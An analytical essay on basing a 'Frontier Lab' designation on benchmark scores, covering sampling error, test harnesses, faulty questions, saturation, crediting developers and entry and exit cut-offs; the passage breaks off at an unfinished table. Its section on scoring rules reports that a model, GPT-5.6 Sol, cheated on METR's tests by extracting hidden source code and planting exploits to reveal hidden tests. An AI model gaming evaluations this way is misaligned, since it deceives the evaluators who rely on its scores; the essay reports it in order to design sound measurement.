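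FrontierMath Tier 4 is Epoch AI's set of 43 research-level mathematics problems. With that many problems, a score of 50 per cent has a standard error of 7.6 percentage points and a 95 per cent margin of error of about 15 points either way. The public part of SWE-bench Pro, a programming test, has 731 tasks, so the margin for the same score is about 3.6 points. Tier 4's margin is slightly wider in practice, because Epoch AI has published two of the problems and normally scores models on the other 41.

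For a developer near the cut-off, a margin of error of 15 points makes the result partly a matter of chance. If the cut-off is 50 per cent, a model whose true rate is 45 per cent has about one chance in four of reaching it on 43 questions, and a model whose true rate is 55 per cent has the same chance of missing it. With 731 questions, either error happens about once in 300 tests.

Chance can produce large differences in benchmark scores, as results on FrontierMath show. OpenAI funded the benchmark and could see 28 of its 48 Tier 4 problems. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reported that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25 per cent of those 28 problems and 55 per cent of the other 20, a 30-point gap that Epoch AI did not count as statistically significant. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reported that GPT-5 Pro solved six of the 48 problems in each of two runs, but not the same six.

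Sampling error still matters if the law names a set of questions and a passing score. A developer might object that the result is then a fact about those questions, but the title is supposed to indicate ability beyond them. A developer that lost the title by one answer would reasonably ask whether it would have passed with a different set.

A decision rule can deal with this by stating how often the body will accept each kind of mistake. False inclusion means giving the title to a model that is truly below the line, and false exclusion means treating a model truly above it as ordinary. Suppose the body tolerates a 5 per cent chance of either for a model right at a 50 per cent cut-off. It would then need two lines:

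| | 43 questions | 731 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 95% margin at a 50% score | 15 points | 3.6 points |
| Right answers needed for the title | 28 (65%) | 389 (53%) |
| Right answers at or below which the model is exempt | 15 (35%) | 342 (47%) |
| Undecided | 16 to 27 | 343 to 388 |

A model in the undecided band would answer more questions it had not seen. Meanwhile, it would go to the danger assessment, since an unnecessary review does little harm, but its developer would not get the title. On the small test, a model with 23 right answers would remain undecided despite scoring 53 per cent.

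By the same reasoning, to keep the chance of each mistake at 5 per cent for models whose true rates are d away from a 50 per cent cut-off, the body needs roughly n = 0.25 × (1.645/d)² questions, where 1.645 is the number of standard errors that leaves 5 per cent in one tail. That is about 270 questions for models five points away and about 1,700 for models two points away. Halving the distance quadruples the number of questions, so at some point the body will do better to accept an undecided band than to pay for a longer test.

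### The same model under different test conditions

Adding questions to a benchmark reduces sampling error but not the effect of test conditions on scores. The test harness, which is the software, tools, prompts and budget used to run a model on a benchmark, can affect the score more than the choice of model does.

The clearest case is ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based games in which a model must discover the rules and the goal without instructions. ARC Prize, which makes the benchmark, reports two results for the same model in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. With the Standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model writes, Astra's best score was 62.7 per cent. With the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations, its best score was 99.9 per cent. If the cut-off were 80 per cent, OpenAI would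 qualify as a Frontier Lab only under the Provider Adapter harness.

| Astra's reasoning setting | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Difference | Standard cost, rounded | Provider Adapter cost, rounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 points | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 points | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 points | $48,000 | $19,000 |
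| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 points | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 points | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 points | $26,000 | $17,000 |

Costs also matter, because if the body had capped spending at $20,000, no Standard run could have finished, but four of the six Provider Adapter runs would have. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reported that Astra scored 34 points higher with reasoning switched off in the adapter than at maximum reasoning in the Standard harness. News reports, including TNW's own, had compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with 7.8 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so the like-for-like figure for Astra is 62.7 per cent.

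OpenAI had already objected to the generic harness before Astra came out. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Bigio and Sanders found that the harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. Retaining the reasoning and compressing the record raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. They argue that these settings match how OpenAI trains its models and how customers use them. OpenAI benefits from the higher score, but the argument is sound for real use. ARC Prize's case for the Standard harness is also sound, because every model faces the same minimal interface and differences in score cannot come from engineering around the model. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* likewise uses one setup for all models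 rather than each developer's own.

For the danger assessment, the body should use the most capable harness that a customer or an attacker could realistically have. Choosing a harness for the title is harder, because a common harness makes the comparison fair but may penalise a model by leaving out a feature that all its users have. A reasonable compromise would let each developer use any features it offers to the public, within the same budget for everyone. The common-harness score would be published beside the result, and the body would have to state in advance which of the two scores the cut-off applies to.

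A cut-off set at human level depends on the scoring rule too. ARC Prize says people can solve every ARC-AGI-3 environment, which suggests a human standard of 100 per cent. But the score also counts how many moves a player uses, and Bigio and Sanders estimate from the official logs that the average human tester scored 48 per cent on the public set. "Human level" could therefore mean either figure.

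The number of attempts also changes results. GPT-5 Pro's two Tier 4 runs each solved 13 per cent of the problems, but together they solved 17 per cent. If chance alone had decided which problems each run solved, the combined figure would have been about 23 per cent. Willison's figures for Astra include 99.2 per cent on a test of analysing compiled software "within four attempts", which is not comparable with a single-attempt score. Tools also matter. When Epoch AI pooled many runs on FrontierMath, ChatGPT Agent, the only model with a web search tool, solved 14 problems that no other model had solved.

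Scoring rules can move a result further than any of these. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon: the length of task, in skilled human working time, that the model completes half the time. When it tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model often cheated. In one task Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer, and in others it packed its interim submissions with exploits that revealed the hidden tests. METR obtained three estimates from the same runs:

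| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these a robust measurement. Discarding the cheating attempts left it with no data for several informative long tasks, and The Decoder reports that only five of the suite's 228 tasks take 16 hours or more. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had earlier reached at least 16 hours, so whether Sol ranks below it or possibly far above it depends only on the scoring rule.

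The cut-off for the title should count cheating as failure, because a developer should not earn prestige from a model that cheated. For the danger assessment, cheating is evidence of both skill and a willingness to break rules, so the body should record each case and pass it on. METR also warns that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats. The rule must therefore fix that wording too, and require the instructions to state plainly what the model may not do.

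### Faulty questions

Even a large test under fixed conditions can give the wrong result if its questions are faulty. In 2026, OpenAI published two audits of programming benchmarks that show the scale of the problem. OpenAI has an interest in the benchmarks' reputation because they rank models it sells, but it described its methods and gave examples.

SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks from real software projects. A model reads a description of a problem, changes the code, and passes if the result satisfies hidden tests. Three experts had reviewed each task before OpenAI released the benchmark in August 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that at least six engineers examined each of the 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. They found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of these tasks. In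 one, the hidden tests required a function name that the description never mentioned, so correct solutions failed.

OpenAI audited only tasks that models often failed, where faults were most likely, so the 59.4 per cent does not apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16 per cent of the 500, and the audit did not check the 362 tasks outside its sample. The best models had reached 80.9 per cent. If all 82 tasks were impossible, the highest attainable score would be about 84 per cent, so a cut-off of 85 might have excluded every honest developer. Some models did pass nearly impossible tasks, apparently because the solutions were in their training data.

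OpenAI then recommended SWE-bench Pro but later withdrew the recommendation. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents reviewed the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final judgement that 200 were broken, or 27.4 per cent of all the public tasks. Engineers who reviewed the same tasks found 249 broken, or 34.1 per cent. Neither group examined the other 445 tasks in depth, so both figures could be too low. The reviewers also disagreed about some of the faults.

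Faults in a benchmark can lower scores, when overly strict tests fail correct work, or raise them, when weak tests pass incomplete work. The top score on SWE-bench Pro was 80.3 per cent, or about 587 tasks, but the agents counted only 531 sound tasks and the engineers only 482. The best model must therefore have passed at least 56 tasks that the agents considered broken and at least 105 that the engineers did. A body could not correct such a score by adding a few points.

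Mathematics benchmarks have had similar trouble, even when experts wrote them. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that in January 2026 the organisation found a grading error in one Tier 4 problem and an error in the statement of another. It regraded old answers to the first and gave the corrected version of the second to every model that had scored above 10 per cent. Some scores rose although the models had not changed. In May, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of all the problems. By the time Epoch AI released the corrected set on 12 June, the figure had reached 42 per cent. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 12 corrected and seven deleted problems, together 38 per cent of the original 50 in Tier 4.

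With a legal cut-off, each correction to a benchmark could give a developer the title or take it away. The body would need to say in advance whether it would rescore past results. It should rescore them at least for developers near the cut-off, and the margin it publishes should allow for faulty questions as well as sampling error.

### Short lives and quarterly revision

Even a sound benchmark can saturate quickly. When FrontierMath Tier 4 appeared in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent of it. Fourteen months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent (40 of the 41 private problems). It then solved the last problem no model had solved, and Epoch AI declared the test saturated, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), a report by the Chinese outlet QbitAI (量子位).

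The two scores come from different versions of the problem set, so corrections to the problems may explain part of the rise, but they cannot explain most of it. Even if the early model had solved all 19 faulty problems in corrected form, its score would have been at most 38 points higher, and the actual rise was about 93 points.

Epoch AI points out that a benchmark with a steep curve in the ECI formula is likely to saturate quickly, while one with a shallow curve can separate models over a wider range. But the steep test is more precise near its difficulty level. At a score of 50 per cent, one ECI point is worth about 5 percentage points on a test with a slope of 0.21, but only 2 on a test with a slope of 0.08. A sampling margin of 15 percentage points therefore equals about three ECI points on the steep test and more than seven on the shallow one. A standards body wants a steep test with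 its difficulty at the cut-off, but will have to replace tests of that kind most often.

Hassabis suggests updating the danger assessments "perhaps quarterly to start" and replacing saturated benchmarks. He says only that the qualifying benchmarks should be updated regularly, but the same timetable would be a natural choice. The best Tier 4 score rose by an average of about 20 points a quarter. The best SWE-bench Pro score rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months, or about 21 points a quarter. At that pace, a test on which the best model scores 60 per cent would be saturated in about six months, so quarterly reviews would usually leave time to replace it.

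Scheduled revisions could still miss a jump in scores. On ARC-AGI-3 under the Standard harness, OpenAI's best result rose from 7.8 per cent with Sol to 62.7 per cent with Astra, and both models appeared in the same summer. A body that had set its cut-off after seeing Sol could have found the test out of date at its next meeting. The body therefore also needs the power to act between scheduled revisions, for instance when a model passes 90 per cent.

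Faults in benchmarks have taken much longer than three months to find. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified came 18 months after the benchmark's release, and Epoch AI's large correction of Tier 4 came 11 months after launch. If the body introduced a new test every quarter and waited for outsiders to find the errors, it would usually be awarding titles based on questions that nobody had properly checked. AI-assisted review makes faster audits possible, and Epoch AI released its corrected set only about a month after its public warning. But someone must do this work before the test counts. The Decoder noted that OpenAI named no replacement when it gave up on SWE-bench Pro, which Artificial Analysis had already removed from its coding index in mid-June. If the body discovered a fault and had no reserve test ready, it too would have no replacement, and it would need one to award titles.

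The replacement can also be too hard. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom) contains 68 mathematical conjectures that were still open in August 2026. A model must prove or disprove each one in Lean, a program that checks proofs, which removes the risk of a wrong answer key. The budget is $300 per problem, or $20,400 per model, which is affordable. Of the five models tested, Astra scored 3 per cent and the others scored zero. The test can show that Astra is ahead, but it can't be used to set a cut-off between the other four. Epoch AI acknowledges that the choice of problems also depends on one mathematician's taste.

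Quarterly inspection is therefore sensible, but quarterly replacement is not. A workable procedure would be:

1. Keep at least one audited reserve test, with its known error rate on record.
2. Before a switch, run several already rated models on both the old test and the new one. Use their results to find the new score that corresponds to the old level of ability.
3. If the body also wants to raise the level, announce that as a separate decision, so that developers can tell a harder standard from a harder test.
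4. Retire a test early if the best model passes 90 per cent or if known faults could change who qualifies.

### What a published cut-off must state

"At least 50 per cent on benchmark X" is not a usable rule, because two honest testers could follow it and reach different results. Naming the benchmark is not enough, because its contents can change between versions. Epoch AI notes that one version of FrontierMath had 180 problems and a later one had 290.

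Epoch AI's instructions for Tier 4 are almost as detailed as a rule would need to be. They give the exact prompt, the version of every software library and a limit of one million tokens per problem, input and output combined. The model must submit an answer at 660,000 tokens. Each correct answer earns one point, with no points for wrong or missing answers. Epoch AI also publishes its code. To set a cut-off, the body would have to add the passing score, the error margin and how it would treat cheating.

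The example below is for an imaginary test of 800 questions, with the same 5 per cent tolerance for each kind of mistake.

| Item | What the rule must state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Edition, date, number of questions and which are private | Version 3, 1 January, 800 private questions |
| Harness | Software release, full prompt, tools, and what the model may remember | Body's release 3.1; Python but no web search; model keeps its earlier reasoning |
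| Budget | Limits on tokens, time and money | 1 million tokens and $25 per question |
| Attempts | Number allowed, and how they combine | One attempt per question |
| Scoring rule | Credit for right, wrong, missing and cheating answers | One point if right; otherwise zero, with every case of cheating reported |
| Cut-off and error margin | Passing score, tolerated mistakes and what happens in between | Line at 50%; title at 424 right answers; exempt at 376 or fewer; new questions and a danger assessment in between |
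| Corrections and expiry | When the body rescores, and when the cut-off lapses | Rescore within 30 days of confirming a fault; review on 31 March, or earlier if a model passes 90% |

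## Working out which developers qualify

Benchmarks score models, but the title of Frontier Lab would go to organisations. The simplest rule for linking the two is that a developer qualifies if its best eligible model reaches the cut-off. The rule should use the best model, not an average, because also selling small, cheap models doesn't make a lab less capable. The standards body would still have to decide which version of a model to score, which models are eligible and which organisation to credit.

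### From a model's score to a developer's status

The body must choose which reasoning setting's score to count. Artificial Analysis gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 57 points on its Intelligence Index at the maximum setting, 52 at medium (the default) and 43 at low. With a cut-off of 55, OpenAI would qualify at the three highest settings but not at the default. The strongest setting that customers can buy is the better choice because the title is about what an organisation can build.

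Sometimes a developer gives a stronger version of a model only to selected partners. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) scored the public version of Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 at 61 and a limited preview at 62. On these scores, Meta would have met a cut-off of 62 only if previews counted.

Benchmark publishers don't always name developers consistently. Epoch AI lists Gemini 2.5 Pro under Google DeepMind, whereas Artificial Analysis lists Gemini models under Google. The table for Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* lists Moonshot AI as Kimi, the name of its product. Elsewhere Artificial Analysis calls xAI "SpaceXAI". These differences are tolerable in a ranking, but a scheme that attaches duties to a status needs to identify the legal entities involved.

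The body could go from a score to a status in five steps:

1. The developer names its legal entity, its parent companies and subsidiaries, and any other model from which it built the one it is submitting.
2. The body tests the model at the strongest setting that customers or partners can use.
3. It credits the score to the organisation whose training produced the ability.
4. It compares each organisation's highest credited score with the cut-off.
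5. It enters the developer, the model, the version of the test and the date in a public register.

The third step identifies who deserves the prestige, but not always who should carry the duties. A duty to protect a model from theft, for example, has to fall on whoever holds the model. Usually one company both trained the model and controls it. The cases below are hard mostly because one party trained the model and another controls it, or because nobody outside can check.

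### Hard cases

A model that its developer uses only internally would not reach Hassabis's review, which takes place before release. Someone could still steal the model, and it could still misbehave while staff use it, so the developer's duties should begin when it puts the model to regular work. The developer should receive the title only after the body has tested the model, because otherwise any company could claim to have a better unreleased one. A developer may not want rivals to learn that the model exists, so it should be free to delay the announcement of the title, but its duties should not be delayed.

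**A developer's model may be a fine-tuned copy of an open-weight model.** Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, and it can cost very little. In August 2026, Willison reported that Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B, which has 27 billion parameters, scored 52 on the Intelligence Index, one point behind a DeepSeek model with 1.7 trillion. If the cut-off had been 50 on that version of the index, everyone who downloaded Qwen 3.8 27B would have had a frontier model.

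The body should test the modified copy and the original under the same conditions. If the original already reaches the cut-off, the modifier has not shown that they can build a frontier model and gets no title. If the cut-off is 50 and the original scores 44 but the copy scores 51, the modifier has a fair claim to the title, provided the gain is larger than the margin of error. The register should then name the original too. A copy with its safeguards removed may score no higher than the original and so earn no title, but it still needs its own danger assessment.

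In distillation, a developer trains its model on a stronger model's answers. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, a DeepLearning.AI article, reports that White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said in July 2026 that Moonshot had built Kimi K3 by distilling Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions.

A distilled model can do whatever its score indicates, and customers and attackers will not care where the ability came from, so the body can apply duties to its developer as usual. One view is that distillation should still disqualify the model from the title, which would otherwise honour copying. The body should count the score towards the title unless someone proves the allegation, because rivals gain from making one. Held-out tests would help, since a model that has copied its teacher's performance on familiar questions should do worse on unfamiliar ones.

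**Joint ventures and acquired labs.** If two companies own a lab together, only the lab should hold the title, because otherwise one model would produce three Frontier Labs. The parents can still share the duties if they hold copies of the model. After a takeover, the lab should keep its title under its own name, and the buyer should not get one for its whole group until a model trained under its ownership qualifies. This stops a company from buying the prestige outright, but a buyer that dissolves the lab loses the title at the next review.

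**A foreign developer.** Hassabis would treat models from every country alike. The body could test an open-weight model without its developer's cooperation, and should do so on its own machines. Testers who want to keep their questions private often avoid a Chinese developer's own service and use an outside host, but *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, warns that some hosts may run the models badly and make them look weaker than they are. A foreign closed model is harder to test, because the body would have to send its questions to the developer.

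**A withdrawn model.** In June 2026, while the US export-control order kept Anthropic's strongest models off the market, Artificial Analysis kept Claude Fable 5 in its results but distinguished it from available models. This is a sensible precedent for the title. A developer can still build a model after a government stops its sale, so it should keep the title during a temporary withdrawal for a grace period of perhaps six months. If the developer retires the model for good, its next-best model should count from the next review. The duty to guard the model should last as long as the developer keeps a copy. A developer cannot withdraw an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

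### Eleven developers at three cut-offs

The lists below apply illustrative cut-offs of 50, 45 and 38 to real scores. Nobody has proposed these cut-offs for a law or a standards body.

Artificial Analysis has moved to version 5.0 of its index, but few models had a score on it at first. Raschka (2026) found on 2 November that 87 of the models in his gallery of AI model designs had a page at Artificial Analysis, but only 15 had a version 5.0 total. The fuller list therefore gives the version 4.3 score of each developer's best model as of 6 October 2026. The figures for Meta and Alibaba come from Artificial Analysis' announcement of version 4.3 on 7 September.

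| Developer | Best model | Score | At 50 | At 45 | At 38 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 53 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Gemini 4 Argon | 48 or more | Uncertain | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.3 | 48 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Xiaomi | MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 46.3 (its own figure) | No | If the body accepts it | If the body accepts it |
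| xAI | Grok | 46 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.3 | 45 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3 | 44 | No | No | Yes |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.8 | 40 | No | No | Yes |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 39 | No | No | Yes |
| Mistral | Mistral Large 4 | 38 | No | No | Yes |

Google's entry is inferred from Artificial Analysis's announcement on 30 September that Gemini 4 Argon had put Google back among the top three labs. Argon must therefore have scored at least as high as Meta's best model, but it may not have reached 50.

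A cut-off of 50 produces two or three Frontier Labs, 45 produces six or seven, and 38 produces up to eleven. Only the lowest cut-off includes a developer from outside the United States and China. Z.ai and Mistral each have a published score equal to one of the cut-offs, but published scores are rounded to whole numbers, so a true score of 44.6 would appear as 45. The rule must specify whether the body rounds scores before comparing them with the cut-off.

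The list was out of date within a week. LLMBase's *AI Model Ranking (LLM Leaderboard)* gives 55.8 points to Meta's Muse Wonder Full, which was released on 12 October. LLMBase is a third-party site, but its scores for other models match version 4.3. That score would have made Meta a Frontier Lab with a threshold of 50 points and put it ahead of OpenAI. Google's position had changed even faster. On 4 September Artificial Analysis ranked it seventh among labs, behind Moonshot and Z.ai, so a title for the top six would have excluded Google, even though Hassabis was running its AI laboratory when he proposed the scheme.

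### The same models on a new version

Version 5.0 of the index gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge, and Artificial Analysis describes it as primarily a test of English text. The change of version did not move every model in the same direction:

| Model | Version 4.3 | Version 5.0 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 58 | 59 | +1 |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 53 | 57 | +4 |
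| Muse Wonder Full (Meta) | 55.8 | 49.7 | −6.1 |
| Mistral Large 4 (Mistral) | 38 | 26.0 | −12 |

The version 5.0 figure for Muse Wonder Full comes from LLMBase. Meta would miss a cut-off of 50 by 0.3 points, or reach it if the body rounded scores. Mistral's model, which had just met the lowest cut-off, would fall 12 points below it. Google had released Gemini 4 Carbon, which scored 60 in Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard*. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI would therefore be the Frontier Labs among these five developers at a cut-off of 50 on version 5.0.

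Running old models on both versions to find an equivalent cut-off would not fully solve this. Meta is ahead of OpenAI on version 4.3 but behind it on version 5.0, so no single cut-off on the new version can reproduce every possible list from the old one. The body would have to accept that changing a test changes which developers count as frontier, and let existing titles stand until the next regular review.

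The scale of this index often changes substantially. The Decoder reported that version 4.0 cut the top score from 73 to 50. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 66 on 2 September 2026 and 53 on 7 September, after the move to version 4.3, while the limited preview of Muse Spark 1.3 fell from 62 to 48. Even a minor revision in August, which mostly changed the models that grade answers, raised one Meta model's score by 2.7 points, according to Artificial Analysis.

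By late November the leaders had changed again. Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first, apparently with a score of 65, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second. Choosing a different test would change the developers' order more than these releases did. In GDPval-AA, models carry out tasks from 44 occupations and are ranked by blind comparisons of their work. In the November results, Anthropic, Meta, Moonshot and Alibaba each had a model above 1,800 points. Google's best model had 1,733, and none of the top 15 entries came from OpenAI.

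### Fixed and moving cut-offs

A fixed cut-off lets in more developers as AI improves. For most of the period since late 2022, one or two labs at a time led the Intelligence Index. Then, as Artificial Analysis reported on 17 July 2026, SpaceXAI, Moonshot, Meta and Z.ai all came within ten points of the leader in about six weeks. The top score was then about 60, so four more developers would have qualified as Frontier Labs under a fixed cut-off of 50.

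The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is better for comparing cut-offs over time, because it places old and new models on one scale. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. Consider a fixed cut-off at 155, which a model first crossed in February 2026, and a moving cut-off 7 points below the leader, equal to half a year of progress. If the leader was at 155 in February and improved steadily, the figures would be:

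| Date | Leader | Moving cut-off | Fixed cut-off | Developer 4 months behind | Developer 12 months behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | 155 | 148 | 155 | 150.3 | 141 |
| June 2026 | 159.7 | 152.7 | 155 | 155 | 145.7 |
| August 2026 | 162 | 155 | 155 | 157.3 | 148 |
| February 2027 | 169 | 162 | 155 | 164.3 | 155 |

At first the fixed cut-off is stricter, and only the leader meets it. The developer four months behind meets it in June, and the one a year behind meets it the following February. The moving cut-off becomes the stricter one in August. It always includes the developer four months behind and never the one a year behind, so only developers close to the leader hold the title under it.

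Early on, Meta would have qualified under the moving cut-off but not the fixed one. Tech Jack Solutions' *Meta MuseSpark Earns Independent Epoch AI Validation, Outranking GPT-5.2 on Reasoning* reported an ECI of 154 for Muse Spark, Meta's April 2026 model. That score is one point below the fixed cut-off, a gap well within the uncertainty of most ECI scores. Even if the leader had scored 158, the moving cut-off would have been 151.

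### How soon open-weight developers follow

Epoch AI estimated in *The Epoch Brief* (2026) that since January 2026 the most capable open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by about four months and 8 ECI points on average. On that estimate, the first open-weight model would have reached the fixed cut-off of 155 around June 2026.

The average gap in points is larger than the average lag in months would suggest, since four months of progress at 14 points a year is less than 5 points. The lag is the time since the first closed model as good as the open-weight one appeared, while the gap is measured to the best closed model now. The frontier advances in jumps, so the leader may have moved far ahead since that earlier model appeared. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives an example from the Artificial Analysis index. In June, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 51, matching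 a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, but Claude Fable 5 was already at 60.

Whether a moving cut-off is set in months or ECI points can therefore change which developers qualify. The typical leading open-weight model would easily meet a rule of "no more than six months behind" but would miss a rule of "no more than 7 ECI points behind" by one point. An earlier Epoch AI estimate put the gap at 3 months, or 7 points, which would have placed the average model exactly on the 7-point cut-off.

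A rule in months is also ambiguous in a way that a rule in points is not, because a model's score usually falls between those of two earlier leaders. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 describes counting from the earlier leader just above the model, counting from the one just below, or fitting a smooth line through the scores. For example, a model might score 140 on 17 December 2025. It would be 12 months behind OpenAI's o1, which reached 142.7 on 17 December 2024, and about 15 months behind o1-mini, which reached 136.6 on 12 September 2024. A straight line between those two scores gives about 13.4 months. scaling01 prefers a smooth line, but its shape depends on which kind of curve the body fits.

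The lag also depends on the test. In Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* (2026), the best open-weight model trails by 6 to 7 months on cybersecurity and by about 7 months on a test of furniture assembly from photographs. *How far behind are open models* found that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two compared with private ones, though badly run hosting may explain part of the difference. If that ratio applied to Epoch AI's four-month lag, private benchmarks would show a lag of nearly eight months. A body that switched from public to private questions could unintentionally disqualify some open-weight developers.

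### What a moving cut-off misses

A moving cut-off suits a title, but it is a poor basis for deciding which models need a danger assessment. If a model scoring 155 can help an unskilled person break into a hospital's computers, it can still do so after the leader reaches 169. Under the moving cut-off in the example, however, a new model scoring 155 would be exempt from September 2026 onwards.

Open-weight models make the problem worse. If they reach a dangerous level of cyber ability 6 to 7 months after closed models, the moving cut-off will have risen above that level by about the time anyone can download a model that capable. Nobody can recall downloaded copies, whereas the developer of a closed model can add safeguards to its service or stop offering the model.

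A permanently fixed danger cut-off would eventually send ordinary models for expensive reviews, because defenders also get better tools, and software flaws that a model could exploit in February may no longer exist by September. The body should use a moving cut-off for the title and a fixed one for the danger assessment. It should change the fixed one only on evidence about harm, such as tests showing that the harm has become less likely, and not merely because another company has built a better model.

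### Comparison with compute, revenue and the planned body

Nobody can draw up an equally complete list under the compute laws from public information. OpenAI, for example, has not disclosed GPT-6 Astra's parameter count. Open-weight models allow a rough check. The full name of Alibaba's model in the table, Qwen3.8 2.4T A95B, indicates that it has 2.4 trillion parameters but uses 95 billion for each token. By the usual estimate of six operations per active parameter per token, its main training run would pass the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP at about 17.5 trillion tokens and California's 10^26 at about 175 trillion. Alibaba would qualify at a cut-off of 38, so a lenient benchmark scheme could well include a developer that California's law does not.

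The small Qwen 3.8 27B would need about 62 trillion tokens in its main training run to reach even the European compute threshold. It would be much more likely to qualify under a benchmark.

Grouping the developers by revenue gives yet another result. Google, Meta, Alibaba and Xiaomi all exceed California's $500 million threshold because of their other businesses, although their scores range from the top of the table nearly to the bottom.

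People familiar with the standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning do not expect its first round of assessments to include Meta or many open-weight developers, according to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of The Information's report of 24 September. The body would set benchmarks to decide which models need assessment, and developers left out at first could come under its standards later if their models reached the threshold. The companies have not decided who would be a member.

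That first round does not match the public scores of the time. In early September, any cut-off on the Artificial Analysis index low enough to include Google would also have included Meta, SpaceXAI, Moonshot and Z.ai. Google may have been counting on Gemini 4 Argon, which it announced six days after the report. Once Muse Wonder Full appeared in October, no cut-off on version 4.3 of the index could have included OpenAI and excluded Meta. A cut-off of 50 on version 5.0 could have done so, by a margin of three-tenths of a point. The founders may have practical reasons to begin with themselves, but they could call the result a designation by benchmark only if they named the test and the score.

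### Losing the status

With a single cut-off, a developer near it could gain and lose the title several times a year. The remedy is to set a lower cut-off for losing the title than for gaining it. For instance, a developer might have to come within 7 ECI points of the leader to gain the title, but lose it only after falling more than 14 points behind. The example below follows one imaginary developer through four quarterly reviews.

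| Review | Leader | Developer | Gap | Single cut-off at 7 points | Entry at 7, exit at 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 160 | 154 | 6 | In | In |
| 2 | 163 | 154 | 9 | Out | In |
| 3 | 165 | 159 | 6 | In | In |
| 4 | 170 | 160 | 10 | Out | In |

The distance between the entry and exit lines determines how long a developer can go without a new model. At 14 points a year, a developer that only just qualified and then released nothing would reach the exit line after six months. That seems fair, since Artificial Analysis already marks GPT-6 Astra, released in September, as superseded. The gap would still remove a lab that had fallen well behind. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark* (2026) describes that model as Meta's first frontier-class release since Llama 4 Maverick, a year earlier. If Meta had held the title in April 2025, it would probably have lost the title and then regained it with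 Muse Spark.

The rules for removal could be:

1. A developer can enter at any time, but can lose the title for a low score only at a scheduled review.
2. It loses the title if it is below the exit line at two reviews in a row. One large jump by the leader is then not enough.
3. A new version of the test, or a recalculation of old scores, cannot remove anyone until the body has tested the developer's current best model on the new version.
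4. A developer whose only qualifying model is temporarily off the market keeps the title for up to six months.
5. If the body finds that a qualifying score was false, it removes the title at once and corrects the register.
6. The register keeps the dates of every title, so that "Frontier Lab, April to December 2026" remains a true statement after the title has gone.

Because of the exit line, two developers with equal scores may have different statuses. A lab 10 points behind the leader keeps its title if it already had one, but a newcomer with the same score doesn't get one. The newcomer has a reasonable complaint, which grows stronger as the band widens. The band should be only as wide as needed to allow for ordinary noise and a normal gap between releases.

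None of these rules should end the duties that come with a dangerous model. A developer that stops qualifying because its rivals have improved still holds the model that once qualified. It should keep protecting that model and reporting serious incidents until the model falls below the fixed danger cut-off or the developer has deleted every copy.

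## Deciding who runs the tests: self-certification and its alternatives

The title of Frontier Lab would depend on a test score. The standards body could accept the score the developer reports, check the developer's records, send the model to an outside laboratory for testing, or run the test itself.

### Four ways to get a score

| Arrangement | Cost | Speed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
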